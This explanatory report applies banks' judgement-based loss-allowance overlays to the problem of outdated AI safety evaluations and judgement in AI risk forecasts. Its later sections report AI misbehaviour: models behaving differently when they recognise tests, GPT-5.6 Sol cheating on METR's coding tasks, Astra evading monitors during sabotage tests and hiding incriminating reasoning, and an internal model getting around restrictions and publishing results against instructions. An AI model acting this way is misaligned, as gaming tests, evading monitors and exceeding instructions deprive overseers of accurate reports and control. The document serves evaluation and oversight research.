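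An overlay should also shrink as the losses it covers occur. Bailey found that UK banks had generally reduced their overlays for affordability and refinancing, for example where shocks to income had already reached large parts of their retail portfolios. Suppose half a year has passed since the bank booked its 3.0m overlay for 200 hauliers. It had judged their average PD to be 8%, so it expected eight defaults by now. The table shows, in millions, what the bank should hold if eight have defaulted and if only four have, on the one-year basis and leaving Stage 2 aside.

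| | Eight defaults | Four defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance on defaulted loans | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Model's estimate for the other hauliers | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overlay for the other hauliers | 1.4 | 0.9 |

With eight defaults, the bank's judgement was right, but the overlay still falls by more than half because the allowances for the defaulted loans now include part of the loss it covered, and only six months of the shock remain. Leaving the overlay at 3.0m would make it 1.6m too high.

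With four defaults, the bank also has to reconsider its judged PD of 8%. Four defaults in six months is a rate of 4% a year, but with so few borrowers the low rate may be luck. The variance rule applies again, with the bank's judgement in place of the model. If the judged PD is typically wrong by 3 percentage points and the rate estimated from half a year of defaults by about 2.8, the bank should move 53% of the way from 8% to 4%, to 5.9%. It would move further if twice as many hauliers had the same low default rate. It should move less far if it thinks the shared diesel price makes defaults cluster, and hardly at all if the hauliers are on payment holidays.

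Bailey wants banks to monitor results before and after overlays, for separate groups of borrowers and for each component of ECL. A bank that tracks only the final figure may see an accurate forecast and not notice that its model is badly wrong and an overlay is correcting the error every quarter. If the model alone is accurate and the overlay makes the forecast worse, the bank should release the overlay. If the model needs the same correction year after year, the bank should change the model.

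US lenders face the same choice with the qualitative factors they use under CECL. The US agencies' joint statement lists factors that lenders should consider, including concentrations of credit, lending policies, collateral values and natural disasters. A lender may score each factor and convert the scores into a percentage of loans. This method covers many risks consistently, but it makes adjustments easy to leave in place. If a lender adds 0.10% of loans for "economic conditions" in good years and bad, it is correcting an average error in its model, and changing the model's constant would be simpler and more transparent.

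### When to move a risk into the model

Folpmers argues that the ECB left out the whole life cycle of an overlay. He objects that it doesn't say when a bank has enough data to model a risk, and he asks what should qualify a risk for an overlay and when a bank may drop one without moving the risk into the model. He thinks nobody can predict whether overlays will grow or shrink without such criteria.

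He is right that the criteria are missing, but no single number of quarters would suit every risk, because the number needed depends on how much the driver has varied. In the earlier inflation example, the bank had 28 quarters in which inflation stayed close to 2%. Its estimate of inflation's effect on defaults was typically off by 0.19, compared with 0.15 for a good judgement. With eight more quarters of inflation around 8%, the error would fall to about 0.03 by the same formula. The bank would learn far more from those two unusual years than from the seven ordinary ones before them, and its model would clearly beat the judgement.

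However, the formula overstates the reliability of the new data, because all eight quarters come from one surge. A cautious bank would want data from a second episode or from another country before it relied on the model alone. Until then, it could average the two estimates. A supervisor could reasonably ask each bank to choose and state the accuracy at which it will switch.

During the switch, the bank should run the old and new models side by side and reduce the overlay by the amount the new model adds. If the overlay was 3m and the new model adds 2m, the remaining 1m needs its own justification.

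Folpmers also objects that the ECB treats today's risks as unprecedented, although risks have always changed. But the ECB's case for overlays requires only that the model lack a driver that now matters, not that the present be unusually dangerous.

He also doubts that banks use overlays to manage earnings, as the ECB suspects, partly because the ECB's chart seems to depend on outliers. But a supervisor doesn't need proof of past manipulation to ask banks for release conditions in advance. These conditions would put very little burden on an honest bank and would protect it from suspicion.

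### Independent challenge and disclosure

According to KPMG's (2023) summary of the Prudential Regulation Authority's rules, UK banks need procedures for the independent review of overlays, and whoever approves a model must make sure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. The regulator's final policy, *PS6/23* (2023), adds that adjustments are an important risk-management tool and that banks should apply the rules proportionately.

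Banks have spent decades learning to validate statistical models, but a validator can't test a judgement by rerunning it on old data. According to Bailey, some banks had begun by 2025 to consider what skills their staff would need to review judgement-based overlays. Auditors expected full compliance with the model-risk rules to take several more years.

The variance rule shows how much more a second judgement helps when it is independent. After the shock in the example, one judgement with a typical error of 20 reduces the squared error to 360. If a second person makes an equally good judgement without seeing the first, and the bank averages the two, the squared error falls to about 190. If the reviewer sees the proposed overlay first, the two judgements will probably share most of their errors. With a correlation of 0.8 between those errors, the squared error would be about 330, hardly better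 than with no reviewer. Reviewers should therefore write down their own estimate before they see the proposed one. Their bonuses also shouldn't depend on the year's profit, since averaging doesn't remove a bias that both people share.

Investors get much less information than reviewers. International standards require a bank to explain the inputs, assumptions and methods behind its ECL, but not to report overlays separately. When the IASB completed its review of the impairment rules in 2024, it planned further work on credit-risk disclosures, including those about overlays. That work would have to define overlays, as the European Systemic Risk Board has requested.

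A useful disclosure would show how each overlay changed during the year and why. In the example with four defaults, the hauliers' overlay fell from 3.0m to 0.9m. If defaults had gone as expected, it would still have fallen by about 1.6m as losses arrived and the shock ran its course. The other 0.5m came from the bank's lower estimate of the PD. If the bank reported only the total release of 2.1m, investors could not tell whether its original judgement had been good.

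## Outdated safety evaluations of AI systems and how to refresh them

A developer tests an AI system before release to forecast how often it will behave harmfully under the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs, tools and settings in actual use. But the tests show its behavior only under the evaluation distribution, the mix that the testers chose. The evaluation becomes outdated when the tests no longer represent actual use, even if nobody has changed the system or the tests.

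### Correcting for a changed mix of uses

If the developer can sort use into kinds, the rate of harmful behaviour is

harm rate = Σₖ p(k) × h(k)

Here p(k) is the share of use that is of kind k, taken from usage records, and h(k) is the system's failure rate in that kind of use, taken from the tests. Suppose a developer has run 10,000 tests.

| Kind of use | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of tests | Share of use |
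|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 7,000 | 7 | 0.1% | 70% | 40% |
| Coding advice | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 20% | 30% |
| Acting with tools | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 10% | 30% |

The system failed 0.21% of all tests. Reweighting the results to match actual use gives a failure rate of 40% × 0.1% + 30% × 0.2% + 30% × 1.0%, or 0.40%. Each test with tools now counts three times as much, because tools make up three times as large a share of use as of tests.

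Reweighting needs no new tests, but it makes the estimate less precise. Three-quarters of the new figure depends on ten failures in 1,000 tests, which are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The overall rate could therefore be between 0.24% and 0.65%, even if the other two rates are exactly right.

Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each kind of use stays the same. If people start giving the system longer tasks with the same tools, the 1.0% failure rate is out of date, and no change in the weights will correct it. Reweighting also fails if people use the system in a way the developer never tested, because the weight is the share of use divided by the share of tests, and the share of tests is zero.

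### What 3,000 tests without a failure can show

Suppose a system passes all 3,000 of its independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

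Now suppose that 5% of actual use is of a kind that the tests left out. The tests contain no evidence about it, so without further assumptions the system might fail there every time. The bound on the overall rate is then

95% × 0.1% + 5% × 100% ≈ 5.1%

Everyone may believe that the system sometimes works in the new kind of use, but that belief comes from judgement, not from the tests. A million more clean tests of the old kinds would lower the overall bound only to 5.0%. But 300 clean tests of the new kind would limit the failure rate in that use to about 1% and lower the overall bound to about 0.15%.

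Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use if most use, and all the failures, fall in a region that the tests hardly touch. To set a limit, the tester needs an assumption that links the distribution of tests to the distribution of use. In the example, the assumption is that the tested kinds make up 95% of use and fail as rarely in use as in the tests.

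Kaur, who works at a security firm's research lab, still thinks that a test that finds no failures is useful evidence about common harms. If a model fails on average once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough to reveal a failure with 95% probability. A failure rate of one in 1,000 requires 2,995 prompts, and one in 100,000 requires about 300,000. AdvBench, a popular public test, has 520 prompts, so it would find no failures 59% of the time in a model that fails once in 1,000.

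These figures assume independent prompts, but testers often write many prompts from one template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, Kaur's formula divides the number of tests by 1.9. The 3,000 clean tests then count as only about 1,580 independent tests, and the bound for the tested kinds rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%.

Better attacks can provide far more evidence about a model's safety than extra prompts. Suppose a skilled attacker gets an unsafe model to misbehave in 90% of campaigns and an acceptably safe one in 10%. By Kaur's calculation, one campaign that produces no misbehavior cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one half as often, a tester would need about 4,400 prompts without misbehavior for the same effect. However, the tester has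 to measure the 90% rate on a model known to be unsafe, and developers rarely publish such a figure. A campaign of a hundred linked attempts also counts as only one trial.

### New users, new tools and longer runs

The simplest reason a safety evaluation becomes outdated is that people start using the system differently. They find new tasks for it, change their requests in response to its answers, and connect it to new services. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI graded about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during this time, so users may not have caused all of the variation,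 but either kind of change can make a test result outdated even if the model stays the same.

Many public safety tests never resembled ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public test, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the tests had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 to one another, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. The difference is partly deliberate, because these tests imitate attackers. Nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to show how well they do so.

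Giving a model new tools changes the harm its failures can cause. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, includes the company's usual tests for harmful conversation, but OpenAI says it doesn't believe they reflect the model's real-world risk. A coding model can delete files or send data to a stranger, and no test of its conversation would reveal those failures.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, conclude that developers should test the whole deployed system. An assistant may retrieve documents, remember earlier conversations, pass some requests to a cheaper, weaker model and act on a customer's account. It can give a wrong answer because a document is old or a hard question went to the weaker model, even though each model passed its own tests. Their argument is conceptual, but they explain how an update to one component can invalidate a test of another.

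Longer runs also make harm more likely in each task. Suppose each action that an AI agent takes has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm. A task with ten actions then has a 0.1% chance of harm, and one with 300 actions has a 3% chance. Williams and colleagues say that a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls. A developer that tested only ten-action tasks could measure the risk of each action correctly and still underestimate the risk of a 300-action task thirtyfold.

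### Saturated and leaked tests

A test is saturated when almost every new model passes it. It can no longer detect improvement and may also miss deterioration. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on GPT-5.4 that its older standard tests had become relatively saturated. It had replaced them with harder ones, built around real conversations in which its existing models responded badly. But it warned that failure rates on the harder tests do not represent those in average use.

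Even the harder tests can saturate. In data from Williams and colleagues, four successive GPT-5 models produced no failures on the hard prompts about extremism. In actual use, however, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Both rates are low, but the test did not detect this more than fivefold increase.

If a test leaks into a model's training data, the model may pass because it has learned the expected answers. Its score is then little guide to how it will behave on similar requests from real users. Developers can't always tell when this has happened. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, says one experimental model often claimed to remember its test tasks, but he does not know how the claims arose. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret.

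### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a sharp rise in such recognition. In a later talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes how the two organisations compared an early and a late version of one experimental model from the same training run. The early version's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 2% of cases, and the late version's in 20.6%. He thinks training for greater capability caused the increase.

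This awareness seems to change behaviour. A model behaved deceptively more often when the researchers removed remarks about testing from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks. Hobbhahn also describes an Anthropic experiment on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing some of the internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. He cautions that the causes are not fully clear. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, likewise report that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

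The error in a measured misbehaviour rate depends on how many tests the model recognises without saying so. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases and 1% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the measured rate is 0.79%, a modest error. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate is 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate.

Models can probably recognise nearly all conventional tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asked it to pick out the tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests correctly, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The tests were recognisable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". But a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested during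 the task. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Developers can use this comparison as a warning that their tests look artificial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a check, but adds that a model's not mentioning a test is no evidence that it is unaware of being tested. Training a model not to mention tests would therefore make the check useless. Hobbhahn fears that any remedy might only hide this awareness, not reduce it. In one experiment, researchers removed all examples that mentioned testing from the training data, and awareness still rose during training.

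A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always make the test a worse forecast of its behaviour in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses records of the institute's staff doing real work with a coding agent to separate suspicion about the task from suspicion about the surroundings. If real users set equally odd tasks, the model will be just as suspicious in use, so the test still represents its behaviour there. If an artificial file system makes the model suspicious, the tester has to fix the file system.

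### A measured gap from two mines

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a convenient test can mislead. It compares 112 versions of a model trained to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic field readings, using three tests in a historic silver mine. The first was a random split, which sets aside some of the recorded data for testing. The second used a phone that had supplied no training data, and the third used a new phone carried by a new person.

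The score is precision, the share of the model's guesses for a location that are right, averaged over all locations. Median precision was 0.99 on the random split, 0.80 with a new phone and 0.53 with a new person. When Platte and colleagues compared each version's scores across these tests, the random split typically overstated precision by 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person.

Leakage explains part of the gap. The models used overlapping 14-second stretches of the recordings, and in some versions neighbouring stretches shared 99.86% of their data. A random split puts one stretch in the training data and its near-duplicate in the test. The test was also a poor guide to which version to choose, because among the 83 versions that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher scores tended to do worse with a new phone or person.

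Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine 34 months later with a newer phone and the same models. On the part of the route that was still open, 95% of 299 training runs of one version achieved a precision of at least 0.39, about 16 times the precision expected from guessing. An old model can remain useful even when its original test score greatly overstated its performance.

The figure of 0.41 does not apply to language models. The small models in the mine study learned from two people's walks through a tunnel, while language models learn from an enormous variety of text and should generalise better to an unfamiliar user. The study also measured location errors rather than harmful behaviour. But a language model's test score will likewise overstate how well it handles other people's requests if the test prompts are near-copies of training prompts or come from the same few writers.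 The warning about choosing between models also seems to apply, because OpenAI's hard prompts were little better than chance at predicting which of two models would misbehave more in use.

### Tests drawn from recent use

The most direct way for developers to refresh a test is to take its prompts from recent conversations. Williams and colleagues, three of whom had already described production-based tests in December 2025, call their version deployment simulation. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model grades the replies. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will reply badly after release, and OpenAI later checks the forecast by grading real replies in the same way.

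They compared this method with OpenAI's hard prompts on nine kinds of prohibited content across three releases, 27 cases in all. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

| Change in the real rate | Deployment simulation | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

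The simulation was clearly better for large changes, which matter most, and no better for small ones. For GPT-5.4, it did not beat the even simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. It was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Like a banker's judgement, the simulation is worth using after a break with the past, but developers have to run it every time because they can't know in advance which rates will change.

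These results deserve some caution because OpenAI was testing its own method. The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them afterwards with an improved method, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. They later corrected two errors, which weakened their results, and they disclosed all of this.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues then ran GPT-5.4 on its own recent conversations, so that the prompts were up to date and any remaining error had to come from the simulated setting. Most of the large errors remained. Outdated prompts alone would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error.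 For successive models only months apart, the realism of the tools therefore mattered more than the age of the prompts.

Realistic tools are hard to provide because an unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live systems. To test coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code, past responses from similar tools and read-only network access. A judge model then tried to tell the real runs from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had them. The second rate is about what random guessing would produce, although a better judge might still spot the difference.

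The method also largely removes the signs that a model could use to recognize a test. Simulated conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of test awareness, whereas conventional alignment tests often scored hundreds of times higher.

Outside researchers rarely have access to recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Part of that difference comes from the prompts' age, but WildChat's users also differed from ChatGPT's. Even so, old public data are much more useful than no data, at least for chat.

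Old conversations contain no requests for a tool that does not exist yet, so tests built from them miss the risks the tool creates. OpenAI's main study also left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The new model writes only one reply, so the test misses failures that develop as a user responds, although the researchers found little benefit from simulating several turns.

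Sampling can also miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then reweighting the results to correct for this. Suppose ten conversations in a million lead to a failure, and a filter flags 1% of conversations, including nine of these ten. A random sample of 100,000 would contain about one failure. If half of the sample came from flagged conversations, it would contain about 45, and the developer would multiply each by 0.02 to estimate the true rate. But this sample would probably still miss the failures that the filter doesn't flag, which are likely to include new kinds of risk.

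### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Instead of searching for rare failures, a developer can estimate their rate from prompts that have not yet caused one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model's answers vary. A prompt that produces a refusal today may produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. They measure this probability for each test prompt and study how the highest one grows as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the probability for the worst of n prompts, they assume that

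ln(1 ÷ Q(n)) = c × n^(−k)

with c and k fitted to the ten worst prompts in the test. In the made-up example below, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the left-hand side by 0.75.

| Number of prompts | Harmful answers from the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

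A developer that tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. According to the forecast, if people send a million such prompts, the worst one will produce a harmful answer about once in every 19 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted it to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts was too low in 72%. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

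The formula extrapolates beyond the data, as a loss model does in a record recession, and depends on only ten prompts. It also assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues state that they study only a change in the number of prompts, not in their kind. Attackers who learn from each refusal will write prompts unlike those in the test, and the fitted curve will no longer apply. The method can correct for a test that is too small, but an outdated test needs new prompts before the method can be used.

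### Measures of drift

To know when to refresh a test, a developer can measure how far use has moved away from it. A simple measure adds up the changes in the shares and halves the total:

D = ½ × Σₖ |p(k) − q(k)|

where q(k) is the share of tests of kind k. In the first example, D is ½ × (30 + 10 + 20), or 30%, and the harm rate rose from 0.21% to 0.40%. If everyone had switched to chat instead, D would also be 30%, but the harm rate would have fallen to 0.1%. As with a breach of a loss model's operating boundary, a large D shows that conditions have changed but not whether harm will be higher or lower.

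A small D can also be misleading. If one conversation in 1,000 is of a new kind in which the system fails half the time, D is only 0.1%, but the harm rate rises by 0.05 percentage points, which would increase a rate of 0.1% by half. The share of use that resembles no test is more informative, because it is the 5% in the earlier bound. To estimate it, the developer has to decide which requests are similar enough to the tests, and a request that looks familiar may now be dangerous because the system has a new tool.

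The developer can also track harm directly. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose continuous statistical checks on whether a deployed system stays within set limits. They warn that the correct answers needed for these checks may arrive late or never, much as payment holidays hid defaults from banks. An average can also hide a problem in one group of users, since groups such as teachers and programmers use the same model very differently. Their proposal is general, and they don't test it on conversations with language models.

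Incident counts alone are unreliable evidence of safety, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Their main example is self-driving cars, where companies that drive more miles report more crashes. Suppose an AI developer records 30 incidents in 10 million conversations one month and 60 in 40 million the next. The rate has halved even though the count has doubled. The two rates are comparable only if people used the system for similar tasks and the developer recorded incidents in the same way. For example, a new filter that finds more incidents can raise the recorded rate even if the system has become safer.

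None of these measures gives warning about a tool before people have used it. For a new tool, the developer can instead write tests by hand, or release it to a few users and review what happens. If the developer reviews 3,000 of their conversations and finds no failures, the failure rate among those users is probably no higher than about 0.1%. Jones and colleagues point out that such a trial does not account for later changes in use. Early users may be more careful than later ones, and attackers may need more time to find the tool's weaknesses.

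## Adding judgement to forecasts of AI safety

A developer with a new tool and no suitable tests still has to decide whether to release it, and to whom. It can draw on experts' opinions, the trend across earlier models and incidents among its own staff. Judgements based on this evidence serve roughly the same purpose as an overlay on a loss model. OpenAI and the outside organisations that test its models don't call them overlays, so the comparison with banking is only an analogy, and the two practices differ in several ways.

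For very rare harms, more testing can't replace judgement. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 independent prompts and has to decide whether a model fails at a given rate or at half that rate. Kaur calculates that seeing no failures can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger tests.

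### OpenAI's cyber classifications

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates its models' dangerous abilities and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. In cybersecurity, it rates a model High if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

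| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but models should cross it soon |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |

OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report for the model, that it had no definitive evidence of High capability. It had set minimum scores on three tests: hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability.

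GPT-5.3-Codex scored only slightly higher than the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, but as with a stage transfer, a small change near a threshold had large consequences. The two models did equally well on the puzzles, but GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency. On the web test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 87% of attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex in 90%. With 34 challenges tried three times each, the difference is about three successes in 102, which could easily be chance.

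The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model did well on narrow tasks but completed none of the full scenarios in the CyScenarioBench test. The firm described the High rating as a conservative posture. Irregular's results are compatible with the model still being below High.

The evidence was stronger for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary tests and expert assessments to explain why the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that rating 25 days later. By then Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI feared that the test had leaked into the training data, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened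 operating system, and it found working attacks on both.

OpenAI still needed judgement to apply its own definition to these results. The examples it published concern browser software and an operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to decide whether success against these targets would carry over to others.

### What one company's ratings can show

The rising ratings could reflect a real increase in capability or a more cautious company. The September rating does not confirm the August one as a default would confirm a bank's fears about a borrower, because OpenAI made both judgements, using its own definition and some of the same evidence. Its November 2025 forecast that models would soon reach High has the same weakness. The forecast seemed to come true within three months only because OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure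 that it was.

"Cannot rule out" is also too vague to score. A developer could honestly use it for a 2% chance or a 90% chance. If the developer had used it for ten models and five had later proved Critical, an outsider could infer that it meant about 50%, but one model is too few to infer a probability.

However, outsiders can check some of the facts behind the ratings, because the flaws are in other people's software. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla's classification is better evidence than OpenAI's own account, but it concerns a later model, so it can't show whether the August judgement about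 Astra was right.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also accepted safeguards that, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), could mistakenly stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Although a frightening rating might also attract customers, these decisions suggest that OpenAI believed its rating, which could still be wrong.

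### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside evaluators also have to rely on judgement when a test fails. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

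GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts. Its result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

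Because a model that cheats may or may not have been able to solve the task honestly, counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, and counting it as a success can overstate it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the scoring rule alone determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol looks ordinary or far ahead of its rivals.

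METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

The more likely the trend is to have broken, the less weight it should get. Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 15 hours and is typically wrong by a factor of two. If we treat the wide interval around the 71-hour estimate as roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the variance rule used for overlays gives a combined estimate of about 19 hours. If the trend could be wrong by a factor of ten, the combined estimate is about 40 hours. METR's conclusion is reasonable for a model that continues the trend, but the trend itself is poor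 evidence that a model does so.

METR's judgement was not fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on the evaluation. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

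### When fewer failures are a warning

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been found too. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Astra, released about ten weeks later, did misbehave less. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks in which they could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Either better alignment or a greater ability to recognise such tests could produce that result. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

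OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Suppose the older model misbehaves 20 times and monitors catch 80% of cases, which gives 16 flags. If the new model receives eight flags, it misbehaved ten times if monitors still catch 80% of cases, but 20 times, as often as the older model, if they now catch only 40%.

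Findings about Astra also weakened an earlier expert judgement about monitoring. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's written reasoning, would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to succeed. By September, OpenAI was reporting that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Astra may never attempt this in ordinary use, but METR's conclusion needed review within months.

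### Incidents inside OpenAI

A single failure can be much stronger evidence about a model's failure rate than a test with no failures. Suppose a model fails either once in 100,000 prompts or once in 200,000. By Kaur's method, a test of 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by about 0.3% if the model never fails, and nearly doubles those odds if it fails once.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how failures in use changed the company's judgement. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. When the model met an obstacle, it often kept trying where earlier models would have stopped, and it sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task. It once published a result outside the company despite instructions to share it only internally. The existing tests had not captured such failures.

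OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can have a harmful result. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

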